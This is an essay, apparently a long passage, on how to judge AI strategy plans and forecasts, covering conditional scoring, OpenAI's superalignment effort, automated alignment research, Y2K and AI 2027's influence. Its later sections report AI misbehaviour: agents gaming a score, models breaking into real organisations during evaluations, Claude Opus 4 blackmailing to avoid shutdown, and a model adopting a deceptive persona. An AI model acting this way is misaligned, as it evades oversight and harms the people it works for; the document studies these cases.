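A conditional forecast should go unscored if its condition doesn't come about. This may seem too lenient, but the alternatives are worse. In formal logic, for example, "if there is a deal, there will be a catastrophe" counts as true whenever there is no deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a deal, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if there is one. A forecaster scored by that rule would have to give the statement a probability of 91.5%, which is the 90% chance of no deal plus 15% of the remaining 10%. That number mostly reflects how unlikely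 the deal is and has almost nothing to do with how safe it would be.

Voiding avoids this. Take the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Let q be the chance that the condition arises, r the real probability of the outcome if it does, and p the probability that the forecaster states. If the question is void whenever the condition fails, then:

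expected penalty = q × [(p − r)² + r(1 − r)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals r, whatever the value of q, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But q also multiplies the penalty for being wrong. If the chance of a deal is 10%, a forecaster who understates the danger by 30 percentage points can expect only a tenth of the penalty that the same error would bring on an ordinary question. Authors therefore have the least incentive to be accurate about plans they think nobody will adopt.

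As a result, most of a plan's distinctive claims are never tested: whether the treaty would have lasted, whether companies would have complied and whether the extra years would have made anyone safer. Responsible scaling policies have the same problem. Until one of a company's models crosses the policy's threshold, nobody can observe whether the company would keep its promise to pause.

Even when the condition does arise, a forecaster can score well by predicting what follows it while being wrong about what it causes. For example, governments might sign a deal only after a terrible accident. All the scored forecasts would then come from a world where the accident had frightened people, who might have behaved more cautiously even without a deal.

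An assessor can test some things even if a plan's condition hasn't fully come about, most obviously the probability the author gave it. Plan A put the chance of a deal at 5–20%, and the absence of that one deal is little evidence about whether the estimate was right. But if an author has given similar odds to thirty political events and none has happened, those odds were probably too high. If each event had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of none happening would be about 4%.

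Parts of the mechanism may be testable too. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first inspection hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers can check those costs by building the devices, and a country could run a trial in which one team hides chips and another tries to find them. Failure would count against the plan even if no treaty ever exists, though success would not show that China would let inspectors in.

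Results are hardest to interpret when a plan's conditions are only partly met. Two governments might agree to inspections but refuse to publish research, or a single company might accept rules that the plan wanted for everyone. If a weak version does some good, that supports the plan's mechanism, but if it does none, the benefit may only start above a certain level. An inspection system that misses 15% of chips finds almost nine-tenths as many as one that misses 1.5%, but it could be much less than nine-tenths as useful, because the hidden chips might be enough to build something dangerous. Planners who expect a threshold like this should say so before anyone tries the weak version.

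### Excuses for failed forecasts

The reasons given so far for not counting a failed forecast against planners are good ones, but forecasters whose views were wrong give the same reasons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied about 280 experts who made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Cato Unbound reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. In earlier studies, Tetlock had found that even predictions made with 80% confidence or more came true less than half the time.

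He also asked the experts to explain what had happened. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock lists the defences that they used when a forecast failed:

- The condition was not met. The expert had said that a policy would lead to a certain result, and now argued that nobody had really tried the policy.
- It almost happened. Some experts who had expected Canada to break up pointed to Quebec's referendum of 1995, in which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.
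- Only the timing was off. The event was still on its way, and the expert had merely named too early a date.
- Something from outside interfered, such as a death or a financial crisis that no theory of politics could have included.
- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.
- The forecast gave a probability, and unlikely things sometimes happen.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a failed forecast to prove anything.

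Any of these defences can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed found them much more convincing than experts whose forecasts had come true, even though a forecast can also succeed by luck or because of an outside shock. Tetlock had asked some experts beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view was correct and if a rival view was correct. The experts whose predictions failed then changed their minds much less than their answers implied they should.

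An author may defend a failed plan by saying that one of its conditions was missing. This defence is legitimate if the author stated the condition before the outcome, if other evidence shows it was missing, and if the author would have applied the same standard to a success. The second requirement rules out a common circular argument, in which the only sign that a government did not "really" adopt a policy is that the policy failed. The third is hard to check for one author, but the assessor can look at whether the author treats a rival's near misses the same way as their own.

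An author who says that an event is merely late should give a new date, or a pace from which others can calculate one, and accept a worse grade if that date passes too. The AI Futures Project did this when it published its 65% pace estimate and the dates that followed from it. The group adjusts the scenario's speed if events are "roughly on track", but not if they are "veering off in a different direction entirely". Without a rule for telling these cases apart, this method always lets an author treat a wrong scenario as a slow one. For instance, the smaller lead between companies isn't a delay, because a slower world would not necessarily contain a company that is nine months ahead.

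The claim that a plan's conditions almost came about deserves the least weight. As in the example of the four conditions, near misses are common even when all of a plan's conditions rarely occur together. A near miss helps the author only if it reveals something new, such as a draft treaty that both governments had accepted before an unrelated crisis ended the talks.

### A plan that nobody carried out

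The defence that "nobody really tried it" is strongest when there was a public promise to try. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at this work, and then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. To make the first one trustworthy, they would:

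1. train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI systems to help with the judging and studying how lessons from easier tasks carry over;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that these methods caught them.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team never received close to that share and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He relied on a half-dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to him. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling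 for compute".

The team had existed for ten and a half of its planned 48 months. This looks like an implementation failure, in which a plan misses its aim because people did not carry it out as written. In a theory failure, people carry out the plan, but its actions do not have the expected effect. Someone else might reasonably try the plan with a firmer commitment after an implementation failure, but doing so after a theory failure would waste money.

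Even this much is hard to establish because OpenAI never defined its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, for which it expected "many teams to contribute", while press accounts usually describe a promise to one team. A strict assessment would have to count all the compute that the company used on the problem, and outsiders don't have those figures. But the refused requests, Leike's account and the breakup of the team all indicate that OpenAI at least gave up on the organisation that its plan depended on.

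The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Most said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said that the shortage had existed from the beginning. If most of them are right, the plan failed because of a crisis that few people could have foreseen. If the shortage was there from the start, the plan relied on a condition that never held, namely that a company under commercial pressure would give a large share of its scarce compute to a team with nothing to sell.

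A planner is still partly responsible when a plan isn't carried out. Persuading people to carry out a plan is part of the planner's job, and a plan that works only if a company ignores its strongest incentives is weak even if its science is right. If several companies in turn promised compute for safety and then withheld it, an assessor should stop treating each case as bad luck.

Others have since tried a version of the theory. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* and a related research post from the spring of 2026, Anthropic described AI agents researching how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, the same question the superalignment team studied in its best-known paper, from December 2023. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

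A larger test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results. The experimenters did not let them copy a stronger model's behaviour and threw out any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

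For all ten problems, the best method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The experimenters also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. On all seven problems for which the researchers made proposals, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

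That comparison favored the agents. The people submitted one idea each, or occasionally two, and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this biases the agents' figure upwards, and they decline to treat the comparison as a direct contest. A chart published by Anthropic shows the agents closing 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, against 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal.

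The experiment is good evidence that AI systems far short of superintelligence can do useful alignment research, a condition that both the superalignment plan and Chan's 2024 plan needed. It also shows that agents can do this cheaply once someone has turned the problem into a score. It is much weaker evidence about the part of the 2023 plan that OpenAI's researchers considered hard, since they wanted an automated researcher for tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad.

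In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the difference matters. They assume for the sake of argument that the AI systems doing the research are not sabotaging it. Somebody still has to judge from the test results whether the next model is safe, and nobody can check that judgement by releasing a dangerous model and seeing what it does. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that people miss. Because the same model produced many of the test results, they may also share a mistaken assumption, in which case twenty reassuring studies may be worth little more than one.

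If they are right, a fully funded superalignment team could have ended in a theory failure that looked like a success. OpenAI's announcement defined solving the problem partly as producing evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety communities, and research with well-hidden errors might convince them too. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to avoid this, helping people judge difficult work and learning how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. The first step of the 2023 plan already included both, and they report little progress on either.

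Recent events support their caution about tests. After three of its models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The August experiment relied on benchmarks and automated audits to measure success. A monitor caught attempts to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 runs. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on its score might try harder.

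The last part of the experiment came closest to the original idea because it had a weaker system align a stronger one, as superalignment requires. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, and within about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems.

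A fair verdict on the superalignment plan would therefore be that OpenAI did not carry it out, that one of its conditions now looks true, and that its central mechanism remains untested on the problems it was meant for. The plan's deadline also hasn't passed. Leike gave the target as mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, so it is still some months too early to claim that the field has missed the four-year goal.

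### What to record about Plan A now

*AI 2040: Plan A* is new enough for people to avoid these difficulties. It recommends a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked that it did. Companies would have to publish their research, and the rules would forbid AI systems from rapidly speeding up their own development.

The story assumes that governments take this advice, but by the authors' own odds the most likely future is one in which nobody carries out the plan. Unless people write some things down now, supporters in 2032 will be able to say that nobody tried it, critics will be able to say that it failed, and neither side will have to give up anything. The most useful things to record are these:

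- What counts as the deal. The authors' 5–20% covers Plan A "or something like it". They should say which countries have to sign, by what date, and whether a treaty with inspections but no open research would qualify.
- The conditions, with a probability for each one given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives the chance of the full set without assuming independence. Besides the political conditions, the plan needs dangerous AI to go on requiring large amounts of hardware. If researchers found a method that ran on a few ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would achieve little.
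- What to do if AI progresses more slowly or quickly than expected. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that the plan does not describe how its advice would change. Without this, nobody can say whether a stall in 2029 would make the plan wrong, early or irrelevant.
- The claims that people can test without a treaty, such as the share of chips in large data centres and the cost of inspection hardware, each with a date and a range. If the hardware turns out to cost ten times as much, the authors should already have said whether the plan survives.
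- The expected effect of partial versions. Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe applies to the plan as written. A figure for the same plan without China, or without open research, would show which parts he thinks do the work.
- What would count as a theory failure. If governments sign the deal and inspectors later discover a large secret project, the authors should not be free to decide then whether the project was within their expectations.
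- Any promise of resources, in units that an outsider can check. "A fifth of our chips, measured in chip-hours each quarter, beginning in January" would have settled most of the argument over superalignment.

Someone other than the authors should keep a dated copy of the text and a log of later corrections. Small errors are already turning up. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed a footnote in which the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The authors almost certainly meant 200 times. They should correct it, and the log should give the date of the correction.

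## Allowing for the plan's own effect on events

A plan's author can also influence whether its conditions come about. If officials read *AI 2040* and sign a deal with China, the 5–20% chance that Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave such a deal will look too low, partly because of what they published. A warning can have the opposite effect, since people who take it seriously may prevent what it describes. Either way, the assessor would be comparing the text with events it helped cause.

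### Predictions that change their own outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right from the start. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a forecast that fails because people acted on it. He named it the "suicidal prophecy", though it is now usually called a self-defeating prediction.

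Merton's bank was hypothetical, so he could stipulate that it was sound. To test a belief in a real case, he looked for places where people had stopped acting on it. White trade unionists of his time excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that the exclusion drove many of them to break strikes, and his evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers.

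Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. In ordinary statistics the outcomes come from a fixed distribution D. Here they come from D(θ), which depends on θ, the prediction that the forecaster has put into use. The average penalty for the prediction, measured on the outcomes it leads to, is its performative risk:

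PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z stands for an outcome and ℓ for the penalty. A prediction is performatively stable if, once people have reacted to it, no other prediction would fit the resulting outcomes better. In symbols, θ_S is stable if

θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

A stable prediction does not always have the lowest performative risk, because a different prediction would have changed the outcomes and might have made them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the forecaster states a chance of heads of ½ + θ, and the real chance is ½ + μ + εθ, so the real chance moves a little towards the forecast. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the choice with the lowest expected squared error is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and heads then come up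 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% gets a slightly better expected score, even though heads then come up only 77% of the time, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

A warning also raises the question of which forecast is best for the people who hear it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if the forecaster publishes a risk of zero, and falls in a straight line to 10% if the published figure is 40%. The stable forecast, which matches the risk that results from publishing it, is then about 23%. A forecaster who published it would be perfectly calibrated, but everyone would face more than twice the risk they would have faced if the published figure had been 40%. This doesn't justify exaggeration, because the forecaster can honestly publish both the risk if nobody acts and the risk if people do.

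In machine learning, developers often cope by repeatedly retraining a model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this settles on a stable prediction if the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that a suitably adjusted version settles even when the influence is very strong, as long as part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. These results are little help with AI strategy, because nobody can publish a plan, see how the century turns out and try again. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same prediction always has the same effect, but a second warning about the same danger may get less attention than the first.

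### A warning that people heeded

Suppose a warner puts the chance of a disaster at 40% if nothing is done and 10% if people heed the warning, while a sceptic puts it at 10% either way. People heed the warning, and no disaster follows. An assessor who scores the headline forecasts of 40% and 10% by squared error will give the warner a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 and the sceptic a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, so the sceptic appears to have forecast much better.

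But the 40% was a forecast for a world in which nobody acted. For the world that people actually got, the warner and the sceptic agreed, and both gave a 90% chance of no disaster. The result therefore can't decide between them. The possible outcomes, and the probability each of them gave, are:

| What happens | Warner | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| People act, no disaster | 90% | 90% |
| People act, disaster | 10% | 10% |
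| Nobody acts, no disaster | 60% | 90% |
| Nobody acts, disaster | 40% | 10% |

Only cases in which nobody acted can distinguish between the two views, and a single escape is weak evidence. If five similar places all ignored the warning and all escaped, the warner would have given that about an 8% chance and the sceptic about 59%, so the assessor should move a long way towards the sceptic's view. This assumes that the five places faced the same danger, that their outcomes were independent, and that they really did nothing. The last of these can be hard to establish.

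### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned of widespread failures, and governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on finding and fixing the fault, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong when the date changed. Officials credited the repairs, while sceptics said there had never been much to repair.

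The economist John Quiggin makes the sceptics' case in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He had argued it in the Australian press since September 1999, which gave him a reputation to defend but also put his forecast on record before the event. His best evidence comes from places that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. None of these countries had serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared.

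Quiggin also thinks that the evidence was good enough before the date arrived. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their systems already had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system reportedly failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would be expected to fail in 2000.

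Among the defenders, the American government's Y2K council argued that the bug was real and the public hadn't noticed it. The council pointed to surveys from before the new year in which over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults. Quiggin counters that if companies could fix these faults so quickly, most of them could have waited for things to break. A few failures were more serious. One knocked out an American spy satellite for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

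Another reply is that the unprepared countries had less to lose. Some people had said this in advance, which makes it less likely to be an excuse made up afterwards. In December 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that eastern Europe was far behind with its preparations but made little use of older computer systems. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's afraid of Y2K?* quoted an accident analyst in Moscow who thought that Russia's nuclear centres were too old to be at much risk. So Russia's lack of trouble is weak evidence about America. Italy's is stronger evidence because computers were widespread there, and Quiggin calls the excuse absurd for Italy.

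Unprepared countries may also have benefited from other people's work, for instance by using software that American companies had already corrected. This would be like untreated patients in an experiment getting some of the medicine. Quiggin answers that, according to the official story, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad. That is a good answer for lifts and factory equipment, but it is less convincing for standard software, where one correction can reach every customer.

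Italy had also worked on its critical systems, and by December its officials were saying that those systems were ready. The comparison with Italy is therefore between a cheap plan and an expensive one, and the cheap one did about as well. It can't show what would have happened if everyone had left their power stations and payment systems alone. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and would have kept a vigorous effort for systems that have to run continuously. Much of the money was probably wasted, but the claim that the core of the work prevented something serious remains largely untested.

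Nobody had much reason to test whether the Y2K repairs were needed. As Quiggin points out, people who recommended repairing everything ran little risk of blame, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its official account of the effort was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said soon afterwards that the world as we knew it would have ended without the last two years of work, citing his conversations with a lot of experts.

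### The influence of *AI 2027*

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that a forecast will fulfil itself. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write, adding that they hope the story won't come true. If it influences events as they want, it will be a self-defeating prediction. By contrast, Scott Alexander presents Plan A in Astral Codex Ten in the spirit of Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

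A scenario can have effects its authors didn't intend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, calls scenarios like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He argues that these companies want investors to believe that human-level AI is close, and that a frightening story from outsiders helps them raise money and draws attention away from flaws in their own claims. If he is right, a warning about an AI race could speed the race up, and some of the scenario's accuracy would be due to its own influence.

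The best documented sign that the scenario reached government is Vice President JD Vance's interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said he had read the paper by a man who had been on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers concluded that the scenario had failed and perhaps even strengthened the case for racing, since so much of its plot is about a Chinese rival. Others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

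Vance's answer fits both readings, and it also fits the possibility that the scenario didn't change his view. American officials had been treating new technology as a contest with China for years before April 2025. To show that the scenario influenced Vance, one would want a statement he made before reading it, or a decision he explained by referring to it.

Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, an adviser at the White House, was annoyed when Kokotajlo pushed back his dates, which suggests that Krishnan had taken the original dates seriously. Marcus goes much further and says that the country has built its entire AI policy around the idea that such AI is imminent. He may be right about the idea's influence, but many people in the industry were promoting it, and he doesn't identify a policy that would have been different without *AI 2027* or an investor who put in money because of it. Investment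 in AI was growing fast before the scenario came out, so further growth is not evidence of the scenario's influence.

There is better evidence that earlier warnings influenced the companies. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, argues that people who worried about AI in the 2010s went on to help build it. He credits Dario Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano with co-inventing, as a safety technique, a method of training language models on human feedback that made chatbots useful. He also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI, in which Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for one language model while many colleagues doubted it would work.

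These are specific people, decisions and resources, which is much more than anyone has shown for *AI 2027*. We still don't know what would have happened otherwise. henryaj admits that all of it might have happened anyway, although he doubts that others were eager to spend millions on training language models. If the doubters at OpenAI had won the argument, another company might have made the same bet a year or two later. In that case the warnings would have affected when the technology arrived more than whether it did.

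### Writing about misaligned AI

Scenario writers also face the accusation that their stories could teach AI systems to misbehave. A language model first learns to predict text from much of the internet, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, its developers reward the behaviour they want. If the internet is full of stories about AI systems that turn against people, a model that has learned to play the part of an AI might behave like the AI systems in those stories.

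The AI Futures Project replies to this accusation in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining and makes up a growing share of training. Claude, for example, behaves mostly like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. The group also says that one more story would be a tiny fraction of everything ever written. If the problem proved real, companies could filter their training data or add a million stories about AI systems that behave well.

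The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude constantly games its tests, and another copy on documents claiming that it never does. The first copy gamed a test more often, but ordinary post-training aimed at its behaviour mostly removed the difference.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test. They trained several small language models from scratch, changing only what the models read about AI. For some models they added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly or behaved well. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. One of these came from a passage in *AI 2027* about an AI that designs its own successor, so the scenario has at least left a trace in safety research.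 The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action this often:

| What the model read | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

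Training text about AI clearly affects how models behave, but the results give little support to the specific fear about scenarios. The extra stories of bad AI raised the rate by only six points, and not at all in new situations. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one that wasn't. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though bad effects survived post-training in some versions where the stories came late in training. The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI, taken as a whole, does harm. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, cheerful or gloomy, so the result can't show that the gloomy part did the harm.

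These were also small models answering two-option questions, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to large systems that act on their own. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on the same hypothesis. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AI led to the same improvement as documents about well-behaved AI. That would make sense if the benefit came mainly from familiarity with the subject rather than from the example the stories set.

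In a 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that in May 2026 the company said it believed the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. This weakens the AI Futures Project's main argument, because pretraining can evidently still matter in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

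Anthropic's explanation is plausible but not proven. A science-fiction writer, commenting on Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, proposed instead that AI systems in stories resist shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that real systems might do it for the same reason. Anthropic did reduce the behaviour by teaching Claude why it was wrong, but that doesn't show what caused it. *AI 2027* is very unlikely to have caused it, because it came out only weeks before Claude Opus 4.

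The clearest case of harm from a publication involves safety research. Transformer quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which says that during training the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because it had been trained on the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra measures to stop this. Those transcripts were also a tiny share of the training data, but they showed a model called Claude behaving in a particular way. An expert whom the AI Futures Project consulted had worried about this kind of text.

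This makes it harder for an assessor to credit early writers with foresight. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has noticed that AI systems misbehave in ways that closely match older predictions. He suggests three possible reasons: the writers were right, researchers look only for what they expect, or models learned the behaviour from the writers. Claude gave Omohundro's 2008 paper credit when it reported that some of the drives the paper described had since appeared, but whether the paper deserves that credit may depend on which reason is correct.

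### Tracing a plan's influence

The assessor should first look for dated evidence that the plan influenced events, and grade it by how strong it is. Evidence that somebody read the plan is easy to find but proves the least. It means more if an official or a company adopts a term, number or proposal that appeared only in the plan. The best evidence is a record, made at the time of a decision, in which the decision-makers give the plan as a reason, preferably alongside an earlier record of what they had intended to do. Memoirs and interviews from after the outcome deserve less trust, because by then people know whether having influenced events would reflect well or badly on them.

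The next step is to estimate the course of events without the plan. Trends from before publication help, and so do places that the plan didn't reach. Other people may have been giving the same advice, which can make a large difference. Suppose the warner's figures are correct, so that heeding the warning cut the risk of disaster from 40% to 10%. If there was a 70% chance that people would have acted anyway, the risk without this particular warning was 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. The warning then reduced the risk by 9 percentage points, not 30. (How to share the rest among the other people who gave warnings is a separate problem.)

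The claim that "our warning worked" needs evidence that the danger was real, that people acted because of the warning, and that their actions reduced the danger. The absence of a disaster isn't evidence for any of these. Koskinen had plenty of evidence that people acted, some evidence that the fault was real, and almost none that the whole programme was necessary. The claim that a warning backfired needs the same kinds of evidence, and Marcus has so far provided little for *AI 2027*.

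Some of this evidence is cheap to collect if people think of it in time. In 1999 a company could have copied its unrepaired payroll system, set the copy's clock forward to 2000 and recorded what broke. After the new year passed with few failures, not many people would have wanted to pay for that test, and many of the old systems no longer existed. An AI company that adds a safeguard in response to a warning can similarly test the model in a sealed environment with the safeguard switched off. If the model behaves just as well without it, the company should publish that result too.

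## Dividing credit and blame among many actors

In the example of the heeded warning, acting on the warning reduced the risk of disaster by 30 percentage points, but one particular warning reduced it by only 9, because people might well have acted without it. If several people gave the same warning, an assessor who asks about each of them, "Would it have happened without them?", can leave most of the 30 points uncredited. In other situations, asking the same question results in several times more credit than there is to share.

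### Three small cases

Suppose that actors A, B and C bring about a result, and count the whole result as 1.

- Any one of them is enough. Three researchers each report a dangerous flaw to a company, which would have fixed it after a single report. Without any one of them the company would still have fixed it, so each makes no difference. A result like this, with more causes than it needs, is overdetermined.
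- All three are necessary. Three companies sign an agreement that takes effect only with all three signatures. Each makes the whole difference, so the credit adds up to three agreements.
- A is necessary, along with either B or C. A minister can change the law only with a technical report in hand, and two institutes each supply one. The minister makes the whole difference and each institute makes none.

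| What the result needs | Difference each makes alone (A, B, C) | Total | Shapley values (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A, plus B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Totals of zero and three are obviously wrong. The error in the minister's case is easier to miss, because the total is exactly 1 even though the institutes get no credit for a report that somebody had to write.

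The last column comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). An actor's Shapley value is the credit they get for what they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the actors could join one at a time. For the minister and the institutes, the six orders are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. B completes the result in the first, C in the second, and A in the other four, so A gets 4/6 and B and C get 1/6 each.

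For larger groups, let n be the number of actors and v(S) the result that a group S would achieve by itself. Actor i's share is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i then adds. For A in the minister's case:

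- nobody arrives before A: 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3 of the orders, and A adds 0;
- only B does: 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 of the orders, and A adds 1;
- only C does: 1/6 of the orders, and A adds 1;
- both do: 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 of the orders, and A adds 1.

A's share is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. B adds something only when A alone has arrived before it, which happens in 1/6 of the orders, and the same is true of C.

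Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions at once. The shares add up to the whole result, actors with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. The fourth condition is that when two results are scored together, each actor's share is the sum of their shares in the two results.

### Sharing out the past or making a choice

In *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that people trying to do good should stop measuring their impact by the difference each makes alone. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so by that measure neither had any impact. If a donation required the help of several charities, each can claim all of it. Sempere also argued that people who each maximise their own difference can do worse together than people who use Shapley values.

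Suppose three funders are each deciding whether to give $1 million to a project that needs all three grants and would do $2 million worth of good. If each assumes the other two will give, each expects its own $1 million to produce $2 million of good, and together they spend $3 million to get it. A funder who used Shapley values would credit itself with only a third of the good, about $670,000, and decline.

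But if the other two have already paid and can't get their money back, the last million does buy $2 million of good, which is lost if the funder declines. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the general objection to shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before Sempere wrote. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and a lift will raise them if four people stand on a platform. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people, in which case a fifth person would take your place. By equal shares you would save 25 miners by staying, which looks better than saving ten, but 110 people live if you leave and only 100 if you stay.

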